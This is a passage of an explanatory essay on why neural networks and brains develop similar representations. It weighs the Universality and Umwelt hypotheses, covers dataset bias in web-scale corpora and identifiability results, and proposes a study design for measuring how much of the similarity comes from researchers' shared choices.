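Suppose a voxel responds with 1 to the photographs of the beagle and the wolf and with −1 to those of the cat and the lawnmower. In the earlier toy example, model A, which emphasizes the animal, has a first number of 2 for the beagle and the wolf and −2 for the other two. Model B, which emphasizes the grass, has 1 and −1 for the same pairs. Half of A's first number equals the voxel's response to every photograph, and so does B's first number unchanged. Both models therefore get the highest possible brain score without using their second numbers, yet no photograph has the same nearest neighbour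 in both.

Researchers can combine hundreds or thousands of numbers from a real network. They limit the resulting flexibility by penalizing large weights and testing the predictions on new photographs, but they can't remove it entirely. Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted brain responses about equally well even though their representations clearly differed, and concluded that the standard methods may be too flexible. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) had earlier found that nine varied networks all made good predictions after being trained and fitted to the brain data.

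This weakens the evidence that architecture has little effect. If the fitting can make quite different representations score alike, equal scores for transformers and convolutional networks don't show that they represent images the same way. Averaging can also hide differences, since one model may predict responses to animals well and another may predict responses to buildings well, yet both may get the same overall score.

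Flexible fitting is less of a problem for Chen and Bonner's main finding. They repeated their analysis by pairing components one to one, without weighted sums, and largely the same components came out as universal and brain-like. Flexible fitting therefore doesn't seem to explain why the components that networks share are also the ones that resemble brains.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

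Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to both brains and networks in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops, so two systems represent the world similarly to the extent that their constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, surroundings, energy supply and goals, and a network's include its architecture, training data and objective.

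On this view, current networks resemble human brains because they have what Bosch and colleagues call a "human-centric Umwelt". People took the photographs, named the categories and chose objectives that produce representations useful to people. The studies may therefore have sampled only one small region of the possible systems, where similarity is to be expected.

The alternative, which Bosch and colleagues call Universality, is that all sufficiently capable systems approach a single best way to represent the world. They link this view to what Hosseini and colleagues called the Anna Karenina scenario, in which good representations are all alike and each bad one is bad in its own way, as Tolstoy wrote of happy and unhappy families.

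| Question | Single best representation | Umwelt Representation Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why do models match brains? | Both approach the best representation | Their constraints overlap |
| What are the remaining differences? | Errors or incomplete learning | Often useful adaptations to different needs |
| What happens with more data and capacity? | Differences shrink | Differences due to senses, bodies and goals remain |
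| What would a capable model with a bat's senses and goals resemble? | Human and bat brains alike, given enough information | Mainly bat brains |

The two views are closer than the table suggests. Huh and colleagues themselves said that networks may match brains because of "similarities in the task and data constraints both systems are confronted with". Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different information, but all can reveal a solid object in the way. The two groups disagree about how much of a representation is universal in this sense, and whether that part would grow without limit as systems became more capable.

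Bosch and colleagues support their view with differences that look systematic, not random. The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor compared with three in humans, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that help it navigate by the stars. These hardly seem like failed attempts at human vision. Networks also differ from people in consistent ways, such as relying more on texture and less on shape to recognize objects. And models rarely predict a person's brain responses as well as other people's responses do, so people must share some structure that the models lack.

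The animal examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. Huh and colleagues limited their hypothesis to capable systems that perform many tasks and have enough information, which excludes a moth that navigates by the stars. Consistent differences are also compatible with a single best representation, because two systems that fall short of it could do so in predictable ways, as small networks do when they lack the capacity for fine detail.

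Bosch and colleagues reply that extra capacity wouldn't help, because a bee with a larger brain and more data would still have a bee's senses and needs. They also consider a huge model that contains every animal's Umwelt. They expect that it would need a way to select what is relevant to a particular animal, and that only parts of it would resemble any one brain.

Defenders of Universality can point to agreement between models and brains that nobody obviously built in. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022), a network learned to tell individual images apart without being given any categories. It still placed images of the same category near one another, and the similarities among its representations corresponded to those in the human brain. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) found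 a common organization across three sets of brain recordings, with one pathway for the structure of scenes and another for social and biological content. Vision networks captured this organization, and the paper attributes the match to the structure of the external world.

These results make it unlikely that human labels alone produce the agreement. But both studies compared brains with networks trained on images, and the Umwelt hypothesis also predicts agreement when the images suit human needs. The second study also fits poorly with a strong form of Universality, because language models did not capture the same organization. If text and images led to one representation of the world, language models should eventually capture that organization too.

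Further progress seems to offer a clearer test, because if there is a single best representation, systems should become more alike as they improve. If networks have stopped becoming more brain-like, as the Vision Sciences Society abstract indicates, that seems to count against Universality. A defender could reply that the brain is a limited system, and that the best networks are now moving past it towards the world's true structure. That is possible, but then a network's resemblance to the brain would no longer be a reliable sign that it is approaching that structure.

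The Umwelt hypothesis has the opposite problem, because it can accommodate almost any result. Someone can usually explain agreement between two systems by finding a constraint they share, and disagreement by finding one they don't. Bosch and colleagues also allow for similar solutions under rather different constraints, as when light receptors evolved independently several times. To make the hypothesis testable, they would have to say beforehand which constraints matter and how much agreement a given overlap in constraints should produce. They propose to find out by comparing a much wider range of models, including some based on smell or echolocation, with the brains of several species.

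The outcome also matters to neuroscientists, who compare networks with brains partly to learn which tasks and designs make a system brain-like. They can learn this only if networks differ in relevant ways. The organizers of a 2025 debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations*, warned that if the universal view is right, "model comparison is futile". Chen and Bonner produced some of the best evidence for that view, but they also found many components that were only partly shared and partly brain-like, and they expect differences in architecture, task and training data to remain informative.

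## Can the bias be told apart from the data if the data are chosen too?

Laboratories choose their training data just as they choose an architecture, so the corpus and researchers' design choices are hard to separate as explanations of why models are alike. Suppose a model's representation of a beagle is close to its representation of a lawnmower. The reason might be that dogs spend a lot of time on grass, that people like to photograph them there, or that a laboratory kept those photographs and discarded others.

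### How events become training data

Before a network can learn from an event, somebody has to photograph it or write about it and put the result online. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, has to visit the site. The people who build the corpus then decide what to keep and, for some kinds of training, how to label it.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, compare six large image collections, which come from quite different places.

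| Collection | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 100 million | Flickr, a photo-sharing site |
| CC | 12 million | Captioned images from across the internet |
| WIT | 11.5 million | Wikipedia |
| ImageNet | 14 million | Search engines |
| DataComp | 1 billion | Common Crawl |
| LAION | 2 billion | Common Crawl |

As Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, the builders of DataComp and LAION also filtered the images they found, keeping those that matched their captions according to CLIP. CLIP is a trained network, so its representations helped determine which images and captions later networks would learn from. One research choice can affect many models this way, even if their architectures have little in common.

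Text corpora go through similar steps. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studies seven popular corpora, all from Common Crawl. Their builders extract the text from each page, apply simple rules, remove duplicates and sometimes use a trained classifier to pick out better writing. One of the simple rules drops any text that contains a curly bracket, because such text is probably computer code.

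Filters can also favour some writers over others. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarizes earlier findings that GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing from wealthier, larger and urban schools, and that the blocklist for C4, a widely used corpus, was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalized identities.

Dataset builders have to choose what to keep, because much of what a crawler collects is useless for training. Their choices may affect what models learn.

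### Name That Dataset

In 2011 the computer-vision researchers Torralba and Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which the player guesses which image collection a picture came from. This should be hard if every collection is a fair sample of the same visual world. They trained a simple classifier to do it with images from 12 collections, and it did clearly better than chance. They also found that a model trained to recognize cars in one collection might do poorly on the cars in another.

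Researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied collections, and Liu and He repeated the experiment with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each, then tested it on new images, one at a time. It identified the right collection for 84.7% of them, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

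As a control, Liu and He drew three random sets of images from YFCC alone and trained networks to tell them apart. With few enough images, the networks memorized every training example, but they did no better than chance on new images. The real collections must therefore differ in some consistent way that a network can learn.

The control also shows that the game can't detect a bias that all the datasets share. All three random sets have whatever slant YFCC has, yet no network can distinguish them. Two corpora may be hard to tell apart because both are fair samples of the world, or because people selected both in the same way. Liu and He's results seem to include an example of the second. They tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from their six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same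 source and were filtered similarly.

### What gives a collection away?

A network might identify a collection from what its pictures show, or from technical traces unrelated to their content. Liu and He tried to rule out technical traces by blurring the images, adding noise and altering the colours. Accuracy mostly stayed above 75%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou found that these changes had left traces of the images' original sizes, which differ between the collections. Researchers usually resize every image to the same size before training, which leaves patterns that depend on the original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels wide, the networks assigned about 75% to 83% of them to DataComp, where images of that size are common. Shrinking every real image to 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 blurred the patterns, and accuracy fell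 from around 85% to around 70%.

In another experiment, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, leaving only the detail lost in resizing. Networks trained on these remainders identified an image's collection 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the full images. But fine detail includes the edges of objects, so the remainders probably still contained some content.

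In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) replaced each image with a description or sketch that kept only some of its information, then trained a new network to identify which collection the image came from.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
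| Labelled boxes showing where the objects were | 61.9% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (chance) | 33.3% |

A caption can hardly carry traces of resizing, so the 63.8% is good evidence that the collections differ in content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou's own estimate of the difference in content is lower. They had an algorithm sort the images into three clusters based on representations from DINOv2, an earlier version of the DINOv3 network, without using the images' source. When they matched each cluster to the collection that fitted it best, 47% of the images were in the right one. The method is robust to technical traces. When they enlarged DataComp images and mixed them with the originals, clustering separated the two versions no better than chance.

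Clustering can miss real differences, though. Suppose one collection shows dogs and cats on lawns, and another shows dogs and cats on sofas. An algorithm set to find two clusters might separate the dogs from the cats. These clusters would match the collections no better than chance, even though the backgrounds clearly differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters and the match remained weak, but ten is few for such varied images. The original 84.7% is therefore too high as a measure of the difference in content, and 47% is probably too low.

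The remaining differences are easy to recognize. Among the correctly clustered images, those from CC mostly showed people, clothes and interiors. DataComp had product shots, logos and diagrams, and YFCC had landscapes, streets and vehicles. A family's photo album and a shop's catalogue both record the world, but networks trained on them would learn different patterns of what usually appears together.

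### Do the differences carry over into models?

Text corpora can also be told apart, even those built with much the same simple rules, such as C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. Mansour and Heckel trained a network on passages from these three, and it identified the source of 74.8% of new passages. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it was right about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

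No single feature explained the result. Removing line breaks, bullet points and other formatting reduced accuracy to 72%. A simpler classifier that used only how often each word appeared still reached 63%. When a language model rephrased every passage, the network could identify 80% to 83% of them, but the share fell to 66% when the model also avoided unnecessary formatting.

These differences also appear in what trained models generate. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three published language models, each trained on a different corpus, starting from a single word or part of a word. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2% of the generated passages to the right corpus, compared with 89.8% of real passages. Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each of three collections of pictures, and a network correctly identified which generator had produced a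 picture 77.6% of the time.

Models learn the patterns in their corpus, but their representations can still be similar. A language model could reproduce its corpus's line breaks and still treat beagles as similar to wolves. Mahner and colleagues' seven CLIP networks had similar universality although they were trained on different web collections, but that comparison can't reveal a bias that all the collections share.

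### What an ideal learner would recover

Huh and colleagues give the strongest theoretical argument for the world explanation. They show mathematically that, in an idealized world, certain learners must end up with the same representation whether they receive pictures or text.

The derivation uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts. If *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their overall frequencies, then

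PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

The value is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they occur together more often, and negative if less often.

1. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations. Some are real pairs, which occurred close together in time, and the others are random pairs.
2. The learner gives each observation a vector and scores a pair by the dot product of its two vectors. Training raises the scores of real pairs and lowers those of random ones.
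3. If a fraction *p* of all pairs are real, the odds that a given pair (*a*, *b*) is real are *pP*(*a*, *b*) / [(1 − *p*)*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*)]. The best possible score is the logarithm of these odds, which equals PMI(*a*, *b*) plus a constant.
4. Suppose every event produces its own distinct picture and its own distinct sentence. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do two sentences. Pictures and text have the same PMI values, so both learners arrive at the same dot products, apart from a constant.

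Huh and colleagues also tried the idea on real data, using colours. They counted how often colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours so that those with high PMI were close together. They made a similar arrangement from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. However, the people who wrote the text could see colours, and people took the photographs with cameras made for human eyes.

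The derivation depends on several assumptions.

- **Observation loses nothing.** Each event must have its own picture and its own sentence, so that either one would be enough to identify the event.
- **Events are separate and countable.** The idealized world consists of a sequence of distinct events, with no continuous change.
- **Learning is perfect.** The learner has enough data and capacity to find the best score for every pair.
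- **The world is smooth enough for dot products to reproduce PMI exactly.** In Huh and colleagues' proof, different events must occur together no more often than chance, and all to nearly the same degree, while each event must be much likelier to occur near itself. Dogs and leads would break this condition. The group calls it somewhat strict and notes that models could converge without matching PMI exactly.
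- **The training pairs are a fair sample.** Two things must occur together as often in the training data as they do in the world.

Huh and colleagues discuss the first assumption at length, noting that a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. They suggest that when observations lose information, two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. Longer captions increase agreement, as this would predict, but only up to a point.

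Koepke and colleagues tested pictures and captions that don't match one to one. One dataset had 12 generated images for each caption, and another had 11 generated captions for each photograph. The more versions they included, the lower the neighbour score, even when they counted any version of the right item as a match. A modified score that kept the size of the neighbourhood constant did not fall, so they treat the drop as a weakness of the usual measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

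The fair-sample assumption matters most for sociological bias. The proof holds for any sequence of events, including one that people have selected. If photographers and writers recorded the same biased selection, the two learners would still agree perfectly, but they would agree on the statistics of what people record. The proof can therefore explain why models agree without showing that they agree about the world.

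### Selecting items and selecting pairs

Some kinds of selection would change an ideal learner's representation more than others. In the following invented example, the world contains only two kinds of event, *a* and *b*. The like pairs, *aa* and *bb*, each have probability 0.4, and the mixed pairs, *ab* and *ba*, each have probability 0.1. The odds ratio compares the like pairs with the mixed ones:

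odds ratio = *P*(*a*, *a*) × *P*(*b*, *b*) / [*P*(*a*, *b*) × *P*(*b*, *a*)] = 0.16 / 0.01 = 16

This ratio determines how far apart an ideal learner places *a* and *b*. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of each vector's dot product with itself, minus twice their dot product with each other. Each dot product is a PMI value plus the same constant. The constants and the overall frequencies of *a* and *b* cancel, so the squared distance is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

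| What the corpus leaves out | *aa* | *ab* | *ba* | *bb* | Odds ratio | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 16 | 2.77 |
| Half of all *b*s, each at random | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 16 | 2.77 |
| Half of the mixed pairs | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 64 | 4.16 |
| Half of the pairs with any *b* | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 32 | 3.47 |

(The probabilities in the last three rows no longer add up to 1, but rescaling them wouldn't change the odds ratio.)

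In the second row, each *b* has a 50% chance of being left out, so a *bb* pair survives a quarter of the time. The corpus contains far fewer *b*s, but the distance between *a* and *b* stays the same. The individual PMI values change. The value for *bb* rises from 0.47 to 0.98, because two *b*s together are more surprising when *b* is rare. But these changes cancel out when the distance is calculated, so a comparison based on distances would find no difference between this learner and one that saw everything.

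In the third row, the selection depends on the combination. The learner's data contain fewer mixed pairs than the world does, so it places *a* and *b* further apart. If an image corpus and a text corpus both left out half of the mixed pairs, an image learner and a text learner would both arrive at the same incorrect value for the world, 4.16.

Real selection is rarely like the harmless second row. A builder who deletes a web page removes everything on it, which is closer to the last row. Someone who moves the lawnmower before photographing the dog is selecting pairs, and so is a filter that keeps images only if they match their captions. Real networks also fall short of the ideal learner. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, features that were more common in the training data took up more of the representation, so even leaving out single items at random could affect the representation.

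The example also shows when someone could separate the effect of selection from what the world is like. If you knew that the corpus had kept only half of the mixed pairs, you could double their number and recover the original ratio of 16. Laboratories could do this for their own filters if they recorded what they removed, but nobody has such a record of the photographs people didn't take. The correction also wouldn't work if the corpus contained no mixed pairs, because there would be nothing to double.

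### What identifiability theorems settle

Mathematicians call something identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it. The weights of a neural network are usually not identifiable, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Recent theorems concern whether the network's representations are identifiable.

The answer depends on which differences count. Theorems of this kind often establish that two models with the same outputs have representations related by a linear transformation, which can rotate the vectors and also stretch them in some directions and shrink them in others. Models related this way can still differ a lot, as the earlier toy models show. The beagle and the wolf were (2, 1) and (2, −1) in model A, and (1, 2) and (1, −2) in model B. Halving the first number in each of A's vectors and doubling the second gives B's vectors, so the two models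 are linearly related.

The two models can also give identical answers. A classifier typically scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of the input's vector and a vector for that answer. If model A uses (1, 1) for some answer, the beagle scores 3 and the wolf scores 1. If model B uses (2, 0.5) for that answer, the scores are the same. A theorem that holds only up to a linear transformation would count the two representations as the same, even though every photograph has a different nearest neighbour in model A than in model B.

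*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) presents a stronger result for models whose outputs are identifiable, including language models that predict the next word and networks trained on labels. The representations in these models' intermediate layers are also nearly identifiable up to a rigid transformation, which can rotate, reflect or shift all the vectors together but can't stretch them. Rigid transformations preserve distances, so each input would have nearly the same neighbours in two such models. Researchers' choices partly determine how close the match is. In experiments with small networks, the training settings affected the remaining difference as the theory predicted.

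Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that models with very similar outputs can still have quite different representations. In experiments on small photographs, some networks that performed about equally well had substantially different representations. Larger networks tended to be more alike, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument that bigger models converge. Whether similar outputs guarantee similar representations also depends on how researchers measure similarity in each.

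The 2026 paper's title refers to the distinction between statistical and structural identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training on the same data leads to the same result. It is structurally identifiable if the result also matches the hidden causes that produced the data. If every photograph of a beagle in a corpus shows it on a lawn, a hundred training runs might all merge the beagle with the grass. Their agreement would be statistical, and one could not tell from it whether beagles and lawns are separate things.

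To get from statistical to structural identifiability, theorists have to assume something about how the data arose. For web data, that assumption would have to cover what people chose to record and what builders chose to keep. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about theory in general, but they acknowledge that data distributions have "defied simple characterization". They also observe that behaviour common to many models has become more visible as the field has "scaled up and converged on best practices". Because scaling and convergence happened together, their timing can't show which one made models more alike.

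### Why the credit can't always be divided

Even if researchers overcame all these problems and could train any model on any corpus, they might still be unable to say what share of the similarity comes from the data and what share from design choices. The following numbers are invented, and "data" here includes both the world's structure and how the data were selected.

| Similarity between two models | Design choices shared | Design choices not shared |
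|---|---|---|
| **Data shared** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **Data not shared** | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If the two models share design choices, sharing data as well raises their similarity from 0.25 to 0.60, an effect of 0.35. If they don't share design choices, sharing data raises it only from 0.20 to 0.30, an effect of 0.10. Both figures are correct measures of how much the data matter. Likewise, the effect of sharing design choices is 0.30 if the models share data and 0.05 if they don't.

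Models that share both data and design choices score 0.40 higher on similarity than models that share neither. Sharing only data adds 0.10, and sharing only design choices adds 0.05. The other 0.25 appears only when models share both. You could average each factor's effect when the other is shared and when it isn't, which would credit data with 0.225 and design choices with 0.175. These add up to 0.40, but averaging is a convention for dividing the total rather than a finding about the models.

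The size of the joint part also depends on the similarity measure. If the score for sharing both were 0.375 instead of 0.60, the effects of the two causes would multiply. Sharing data would raise similarity by half in either column, so a measure based on the logarithm of the score would show no joint effect.

Li and colleagues came closest to filling in such a table when they varied how much small models' data and tasks overlapped. In one experiment, both networks in a pair saw the same images, which combined shapes, digits and colours, and only the labels varied. One network might learn to name the shape while the other named the digit, or both might name all three features. The more their labels had in common, the more similar their representations were, so the choice of task can make models more alike even when the images stay the same.

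They then used mutual information to measure how well overlap predicted similarity. It was 0.360 for overlap in data, 0.566 for overlap in labels and 0.747 when data and tasks overlapped together. These figures measure how predictable the similarity was, not how much each cause added to it. They can't be read as shares, because the first two already add up to more than the third. They also come from different images and partly different kinds of model.

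In the combined experiments with images, Li and colleagues varied which categories the two networks had in common. Leaving trucks out of a network's training set removes both the photographs of trucks and the task of naming them, so one decision changes both the data and the task. The list of categories behind ImageNet also affects both.

None of these experiments compares models that share neither data nor design choices. Both models in every pair had the same architecture. When Li and colleagues reduced the overlap in data to zero, the two networks were still trained on images from the same collection, much like Liu and He's random sets from YFCC. Comparing a vision model with a language model comes a little closer, but both usually learn by gradient descent from material that people put on the web, and both are often transformers.

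Without that cell, researchers can only start from today's shared practice and change one thing at a time. In the example, changing the data would lower the similarity by 0.35, and changing the design choices would lower it by 0.30. These add up to 0.65, more than the 0.60 the researchers set out to explain.

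## What study could measure the bias?

To measure sociological bias, researchers would need models that share neither their training data nor the usual design choices. The bias would be the average similarity between conventionally designed models, minus the average similarity between models drawn from a much wider range of workable designs. Both groups would have to learn from equally varied data and perform about equally well.

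### Which designs are possible?

The answer depends on the range of designs and the probability of drawing each one. Researchers would have to list the options for architecture, training method and objective, and give each option a probability. They would also need a rule for which networks count as workable. To avoid relying on human benchmarks, they could require that training clearly improve a network's performance on its own objective within a fixed amount of computing.

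No set of probabilities is neutral, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) shows why for objectives. In its theory, hidden variables produce the data, and a network learns many tasks that depend on those variables. If every task in a given class is equally likely, the network recovers the variables only up to an arbitrary one-to-one scrambling, but if simple tasks are even slightly more likely, it recovers them up to a simple transformation.

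Two networks that scrambled the variables differently would contain the same information but might agree on neighbours no more often than chance predicts. A study that sampled all objectives with equal probability could therefore find little similarity, while one that favoured simple objectives could find a lot, even though both studied the same world. You could argue that any animal or engineer faces mostly simple tasks, or that the preference for simple tasks is a human habit. Researchers can't settle this by sampling, but they can fix the probabilities before training any networks, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

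### Designs, corpora and probe sets

A manageable study might use 24 designs, 12 from current practice and 12 from outside it. Researchers would train each design three times on each of four corpora, with a different random start each time, for a total of 288 models. Training many networks in this way is already common. ReSi, a public benchmark used in *From Layers to Networks* (2026), has 14 architectures trained from ten random starts each, on seven datasets of images, text and graphs.

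The corpora should separate what people choose to record from how their instruments record it. Suppose researchers build a device with a camera and an echo sensor that works like a bat's sonar. Volunteers carry some of the devices and press a button when they see something worth recording. Other devices record at random times and in random directions. This gives four corpora, one chosen by people and one recorded at random for each sensor. People would still have designed the sensors and decided roughly where the devices went.

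Every probe set probably reflects some community's preferences. A fair compromise would be to set aside equal numbers of recordings from all four corpora before training and report the results for each corpus separately. Both sensors record every scene together, so a camera model and an echo model can represent the same scene.

The amount of computing seems reasonable. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,773 small language models in about 10,000 hours of graphics-chip time, or under six hours each. At that rate, 50 tuning trials for every design on every corpus, plus the 288 final runs, would take roughly 29,000 hours. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) used 264,000 hours to study how AI agents approach machine-learning tasks.

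Models this small may be less capable than those Huh and colleagues had in mind. Training each design at several sizes would at least show whether the differences shrink as models grow.

### The statistical model

The 288 models form 41,328 pairs. Researchers would calculate a similarity score for each pair, with null calibration, and then fit this model:

*s*ᵢⱼ = μ + δ*D*ᵢⱼ + γ*C*ᵢⱼ + λ*D*ᵢⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

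In words, the similarity of two models is the sum of a baseline, the effect of shared data, the effect of shared choices, any further effect of sharing both, terms for the particular models, and an error term.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s*ᵢⱼ | Similarity of models *i* and *j* |
| *D*ᵢⱼ | 1 if both learned from the same corpus, otherwise 0 |
| *C*ᵢⱼ | Fraction of design choices they share (architecture, training method and objective) |
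| μ | Average similarity of models that share neither |
| δ | What a shared corpus adds when the models share no design choices |
| γ | What sharing every design choice adds when the corpora differ |
| λ | The extra similarity when models share both |
| *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ | How similar each model tends to be to all the others |
| *u*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ | Similarity from groups that nobody recorded |
| *e*ᵢⱼ | Whatever remains |

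With the invented four-cell figures given earlier, μ would be 0.20, δ 0.10, γ 0.05 and λ 0.25.

The terms for individual models are necessary because each model appears in 287 pairs. *Additive and multiplicative effects network models* (Hoff, 2018) illustrates this with trade between 30 countries. In an ordinary regression without such terms, countries whose citizens had more access to government appeared to export more. The estimate was 4.2 times its standard error, and researchers usually treat a ratio above 2 as evidence of an effect. With a term for each country, the estimate stayed the same but the ratio fell to 0.9.

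The estimated effect of the distance between two countries lost little precision (its ratio went from −13.4 to −11.7). Distance describes a pair of countries, unlike access to government, which describes only one. Sharing a corpus also describes a pair, so its effect might be similarly robust. However, runs of the same design are related, as are models trained on the same corpus, so the study should also include terms for each design and corpus. With only four corpora, the study would support much firmer conclusions about those four than about corpora in general.

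The term for unrecorded groups, *u*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ, is the dot product of two short lists of numbers, one for each model in the pair, which the fitting procedure estimates. It could capture an overlooked influence that several designs share. But it could also absorb some of the effect the researchers want to measure, since shared choices create groups of similar models. In Hoff's example, adding this term shrank the estimated effect of distance from −0.064 to −0.041. Researchers should therefore report the results with and without it. Hoff's *Dyadic data analysis with amen* (2015) describes software that fits this kind of statistical model and can handle missing pairs.

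Existing studies use simpler versions of this comparison. *MOSAIC* (2026) studies networks that analyse images of tissue, and compares pairs that share an objective or architecture with pairs that don't. Kim and colleagues included both models' accuracies, and the product of the two, in their regression on shared errors. On their larger set of models, all the variables in the regression together explained 34% of the variation in agreement, so much of that variation came from something else.

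### Where could unusual designs come from?

Automated search usually starts from familiar parts, which may limit its value as a source of unusual architectures. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) notes that traditional methods choose from a fixed set of operations, such as attention heads and convolution filters. According to *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), earlier work found that starting the search from human designs helps. Improving the search in this way may therefore make it less independent of researchers' choices.

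Building networks at random from basic arithmetic operations would go further, but many of them would probably learn nothing. Even modest changes to existing networks tend to hurt performance. In Spiro's collection of published experiments, it fell in 72% of the 154 that replaced a component. As with the earlier removals, though, the rest of each network had presumably been adjusted to suit the original part.

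Nearly all current models are trained with backpropagation, which works backwards from errors, so a study could vary this shared choice by training models without it. One option is to make altered copies of a network and keep those that do better. Another is to strengthen the connection between two units whenever both are active. The evolved skull network from Picbreeder suggests that a different search method can produce a very different internal organization. Some alternatives were designed to approximate backpropagation's corrections, so they would be less independent of it.

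Researchers could also choose objectives that are useless to people, such as predicting an arbitrary mathematical function of a scene. Most objectives tested so far are useful to somebody. Even removing noise from images, the task with the lowest universality in the comparison by Mahner and colleagues, is useful to photographers. An arbitrary objective has the problem described above, since a network might learn a lot about the world and still scramble what it learned.

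Using unusual sensors changes a model's data but not its design. An echo carries no information about colour, so camera and echo models would differ on colour regardless of their builders' habits. The comparison would be fairer for properties that both sensors can detect, such as shape and distance.

Artificial worlds avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know their true structure. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used the positions of 5,075 real cities as a world. Transformers received code names for the cities and answers to geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are, but never the positions.

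Networks that learned only one of the seven kinds of question arranged the cities in quite different ways. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes, for example, and compass questions produced separate clusters. Networks that learned two or three kinds were much more alike, even when they had no kind in common. Their average similarity (CKA) reached about 0.85 in the later layers. Park used the same architecture throughout, so differences in width can't explain the increase.

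This is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' argument that learning more tasks leaves fewer workable solutions. But all seven tasks depended on the same map, and Park chose them all. A researcher more interested in which cities are old or rich might have trained networks that agreed on a different arrangement.

A larger version could include a second world in which the cities swap positions. The statistical model would then have a term for whether two models learned about the same world, which is impossible with real photographs because they all show one world. The data would also need to be more like the web's. Park's answers are all true, so a corpus could probably leave out many questions and still determine the map. Lists of the cities that imaginary travellers mention together would be closer to web data, because selection can distort how often pairs appear.

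### When failure looks like difference

One of Park's tasks was to decide whether two lines between cities cross. Networks trained only on this task failed to learn it, and their similarity to other networks was close to zero. When Park added any other task, the networks learned both. The low similarity came from the failure to learn, but anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the crossing task makes networks represent the world very differently.

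The hardest problem for the study is that conventional designs benefit from years of tuning that unusual ones have not had. If an unusual network represents photographs differently, it may have learned another good solution, or it may just be badly trained.

Giving every design the same amount of computing doesn't solve this. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) matched the total training computation of their candidates but used the same optimizer settings for all of them, following the baseline's creators. A candidate that needed smaller or larger adjustments at each step would have looked worse than it was.

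An equal tuning budget would be fairer, because each design could then have its own settings. But it wouldn't cancel out the experience behind conventional designs. Suppose researchers use past experience to choose the range of settings they try, and 10% of the settings in that range are good for a conventional design but only 1% are good for an unusual one. After 50 random trials, the chance of finding at least one good setting is over 99% for the conventional design and about 40% for the unusual one. The unusual design would need about 460 trials to reach 99%.

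Alternatively, researchers could compare networks that perform equally well, using conventional ones that are smaller or that they stopped training early. This removes the most obvious failures, but has problems of its own:

- Somebody has to choose the test of performance. If it rewards human-like distinctions, it will select the unusual designs that are most like conventional ones.
- Equal performance doesn't imply equally developed representations. In one of Park's networks, the arrangement of cities was largely fixed after about 15% of training, while accuracy continued to rise.
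- Shared choices may make models alike partly by making them capable. Matching on performance would remove that part of the effect.

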